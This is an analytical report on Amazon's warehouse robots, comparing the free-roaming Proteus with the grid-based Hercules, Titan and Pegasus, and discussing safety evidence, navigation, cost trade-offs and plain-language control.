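Amazon's 2022 and 2026 announcements, its profile of the robot and the Texas Instruments case study give no figures for injuries, collisions or near misses involving Proteus. Amazon describes the original as "navigating safely around people", and the robot's years of work in US dock areas could be good evidence for this. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know how many hours the robots have worked and how often they have touched someone.

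Injury rates for whole warehouses can't show how safely Proteus moves among people, because they also include injuries from lifting, picking and other machines. Even a perfect safety record for the original Proteus would only partly apply to the new version, which will probably meet more people on each trip and may carry loads of different shapes. Amazon could start counting contacts with people and protective stops per thousand hours of driving at the new robot's first European site.

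## How Proteus differs from Amazon's other mobile robots

Most of Amazon's mobile robots work on floors that Amazon closes to nearly everyone, using a method developed by Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012 for $775 million. Proteus can work outside these closed floors, although it carries less than some of the other robots.

### How a structured field works

A structured field is a fenced floor with a grid of coded markers. Hercules, the most widely used of Amazon's mobile robots, reads the markers with a downward-facing camera, according to Logistics Matters' *Bot for a heavy duty role* (2023). Each marker gives the robot its coordinates, so small errors can't build up. If the markers are 1 meter apart and a robot misjudges distances by 1%, it is 1 cm off when it reaches the next marker, which corrects the error. On an unmarked floor, the same robot would be a meter off after 100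 meters, so Proteus needs lidar and a map to correct itself. The codes also prevent a robot from confusing two places that look alike, such as neighboring dock doors.

In *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008) described the system they had built at Kiva. Goods sit on shelving units called pods. When a customer's order arrives, a program called the Job Manager assigns it a workstation, a pod and a robot. The robot drives under the pod, lifts it, takes it to the station and turns it so the right side faces the worker. Once the worker has taken the item, the robot puts the pod away, storing pods of popular goods nearer to the stations. The worker stays at the station, where a new side of a pod arrives every six seconds.

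Amazon's accounts of what plans a robot's path on such a floor seem to conflict. In its profile of Proteus, Amazon writes that a central controller sets the older robots' paths. But on its page about Hercules, Amazon writes that the robot "makes key decisions about how it moves independently" while taking overall direction from central software.

Kiva's design shows how both could be true. Each robot had its own planning program, which found a route with A* search but could run on a server instead of on the robot. Amazon may have changed this since 2008, though its later research on congestion also described software that planned each robot's path separately. Hercules can still react to people, pods and other robots in front of it, which it detects with a forward-facing 3D camera.

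People sometimes have to enter the field, usually to repair a robot or pick up something that fell off a pod. Tangermann quotes Brad Porter, then a vice president at Amazon Robotics, as saying that workers used to mark the grid cells where they would be so that the traffic software could route robots around them. Amazon later introduced the Robotic Tech Vest, which TechCrunch compares to suspenders attached to an electronic belt. The vest transmits the wearer's position, and the robots slow down or change their routes. If they still get too close, they stop. Amazon says 25 to 30 people per shift wore the vest at one site in California.

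The vest lets Hercules plan around a wearer its own sensors can't yet detect, which would help at a blind corner. But it works only for people who are wearing one, which is practical on a floor that admits a few trained technicians. Proteus has to stop for anyone who walks through the dock, including a visiting truck driver.

### Hercules, Titan, Pegasus and Xanthus

Hercules carries pods of goods to workers and can lift 1,250 pounds (567 kg). Amazon introduced it in 2017 to succeed a 750-pound model called Atlas. If an order contains several items, the central planner times several robots to arrive one after another, so the worker can put the order together without waiting.

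Titan does similar work with bulkier goods, such as small household appliances and pallets of pet food, and lifts 2,500 pounds (1,134 kg). Amazon introduced it in 2023 at a fulfillment center in San Antonio, Texas. Titan reuses the battery and charging system from Hercules, the computer vision and obstacle detection from Xanthus, and some of the computing hardware from Proteus.

Pegasus carries one package at a time to the chute for its destination, where a small conveyor belt on top of the robot moves the package into the chute. AllAboutLean, a blog about manufacturing and logistics, reports Amazon's claim that this halved the number of packages sent to the wrong place. The blog also describes a version of Pegasus that carries pods, but a reader who claimed to train Amazon's robotics staff disputed this, writing that Pegasus is a sorting attachment for the Hercules drive. Amazon describes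 only the version with a conveyor.

Xanthus, which Amazon presented in 2019, is a thinner base that can take different attachments, including a conveyor, a carrier for plastic totes and a cabinet. According to AllAboutLean, it had a third as many parts as the original Kiva robot and cost half as much.

The evidence that Amazon still uses these robots in 2026 is strongest for the grid robots as a group. Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon Robots Keep Getting Smarter* summarizes a 2026 television report on a four-story center in Kent, Washington, where more than 3,000 grid robots drive on a coded grid. In July 2026, BTW Media described Hercules as a mature machine that still brings pods to workers.

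FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* describes Titan in the present tense in June 2026, but the passage repeats a 2024 Amazon page almost word for word, so it may not reflect newer information. Titan is probably still in use, since it was only three years old and Amazon has not announced a replacement.

Pegasus was in use when Fortune toured a center near Nashville in October 2024, and GeekWire listed Pegasus and Xanthus among Amazon's robots in 2025. Pegasus very likely remains in use, because Amazon still sorts packages with mobile robots. The status of Xanthus is less clear, because Amazon has not published where it is used or how many there are, and the name may now refer mostly to a base for other machines.

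Vulcan and STARK, which Amazon is also expanding in Europe, handle items and totes and are not mobile carriers.

### The robots side by side

The table gives the latest public information on each robot. "Inferred" marks entries that rest on Amazon's general descriptions of its grid robots.

| | Original Proteus | New Proteus | Hercules | Titan | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Carts, up to nearly 900 lb (about 400 kg) | Carts and containers; weight limit not disclosed | Pods, up to 1,250 lb (567 kg) | Bulky goods, up to 2,500 lb (1,134 kg) | One package; weight limit not disclosed |
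| Work area | Dock areas | Anywhere items need moving, including delivery sites | Structured field | Structured field | Structured field (inferred) |
| How it finds its position | Lidar and a map, with floor targets at the drop-off | Not disclosed | Floor markers | Floor markers | Floor markers (inferred) |
| Who sets the path | The robot | "It", meaning the robot or its system | Central software, with some leeway for the robot | Central software | Central software (inferred) |
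| What protects people | Sensors and automatic stops | Not disclosed | Restricted floor, vests and a forward camera | Restricted floor and obstacle detection | Restricted floor (inferred) |
| How orders arrive | From the warehouse management system | From workers, in plain language; other sources not disclosed | From central planning software | From central planning software (inferred) | From central planning software (inferred) |
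| Status | 25 US sites | Laboratory pilots in June 2026; Europe planned for the first half of 2027 | In wide use | Probably in use; number of sites not disclosed | Probably in use; number of sites not disclosed |

Hercules can lift about 40% more than the original Proteus, and Titan can lift almost three times as much. Kiva's robots were driving under loads and lifting them years before Proteus did.

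### What changes between the two versions of Proteus

The new Proteus is meant to work outside the dock area and accept tasks given in plain language. Its exterior has hardly changed, and Amazon announced no new payload.

Engadget called the new robot "fully autonomous" in its headline, as Amazon had called the original in 2022. On its page about the Shreveport center, Amazon says the term means that Proteus "can navigate freely throughout a site", using sensors to detect and avoid objects. This definition covers how the robot moves but not who chooses its jobs.

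The same definition, which Amazon published in 2024, also makes the original sound more wide-ranging than it is, because the original works only in dock areas. Perhaps Amazon meant that the robot could navigate anywhere on a site, even though its job kept it at the dock. If so, using the new version in the rest of the building may depend less on a new way of navigating than on handling other things there, such as doors, narrow aisles and unfamiliar containers.

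The change in work area is probably harder to deliver than the language interface, because a laboratory can't easily reproduce a whole building on a busy evening. The language interface can be tested there with recorded requests and a map of a real site.

### Why Amazon keeps both kinds

Amazon kept its grid robots when it introduced the original Proteus, which needs no grid. Wessling (2022), in *A decade after acquiring Kiva, Amazon unveils its first AMR*, quotes an unnamed source who described structured fields as "more efficient – and often cheaper – when you can use them". The source presumably worked at Amazon, since they called these fields "our legacy systems". They added that autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) make sense where Amazon can't reasonably separate people from the work, and where the work varies more and produces more exceptions.

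The source gave no figures, but there are good reasons to believe the claim. A robot on a closed floor doesn't have to slow down at every blind corner in case someone steps out, so its trips are quicker and easier to predict. This helps the software bring several pods to a station in the right order.

The robots can also be simpler, which matters because a structured field needs so many of them. Wurman and colleagues estimated that a large bookseller would need about 200 robots to serve 25 workstations. In a building with 3,000 robots, like the one in Kent, spending an extra $1,000 per robot on sensors would add $3 million to the cost.

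Keeping people out also saves space, because storage aisles don't have to be wide enough for people to walk and pick goods. Supply Chain Dive reports that Amazon credited its drive units with raising storage capacity by 40%. That increase is relative to Amazon's older storage methods, so it doesn't show how much space AMRs would need for the same job. Robots would probably lose part of the gain if they had to leave room for pedestrians.

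These savings depend on people having little reason to enter the fenced area. On a storage floor, people do nearly all their work at stations around the edge, so a fence obstructs almost nobody. At a loading dock, people fill carts, move them and load trucks in the same space. Fencing it off would mean automating all of that work or passing every cart through a gate. A robot that can work among people is likely to be cheaper overall there, even though the robot itself costs more.

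The source's remark is more than four years old, and sensors and computers may have become cheaper since. Amazon's later decisions are better evidence that the reasoning still holds. A year after announcing Proteus, Amazon introduced Titan for restricted floors, even though it could reuse some Proteus hardware. Its Shreveport center, which opened in 2024, has Hercules, Titan and Proteus robots.

### How far plain-language control could spread

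If Amazon keeps most of its robots on structured fields, typed requests are of little use for most of them. Their jobs come from customers' orders, and the software already has the information to choose a pod and a robot. A worker who receives one pod side every six seconds receives 600 an hour, and typing a request for each would take longer than picking the item.

Proteus works in places where exceptions are common. That is a reason both to use an AMR there and to let people give it instructions, since typed requests are most useful for handling exceptions.

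Plain-language commands could still be useful on a structured field, but people would more likely give them to the software that runs the whole floor than to a single robot. Wurman and colleagues describe an electrician who had to drive a cherry picker, a vehicle with a raised platform, into a working Kiva installation. Staff used Kiva's software to close a large area, and the robots drove around it and kept supplying the workstations. A supervisor could request the same thing by saying, "Keep robots away from the north wall until three o'clock." But a misunderstanding could leave robots driving where someone is working, so Amazon would still need the vests and the robots' own sensors.

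Amazon has not announced plain-language control for Hercules, Titan or Pegasus, so for now its reach depends on how widely Amazon uses Proteus. The original Proteus works at 25 sites, while Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model* reports that Amazon's robot network had more than 300 facilities in 2025. Proteus is therefore in at most about 8% of them, and it is probably a small share of the robots in each, since a single storage floor can have thousands.

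The new version could raise that share without replacing any grid robots, because Amazon wants it for trips outside the structured fields.
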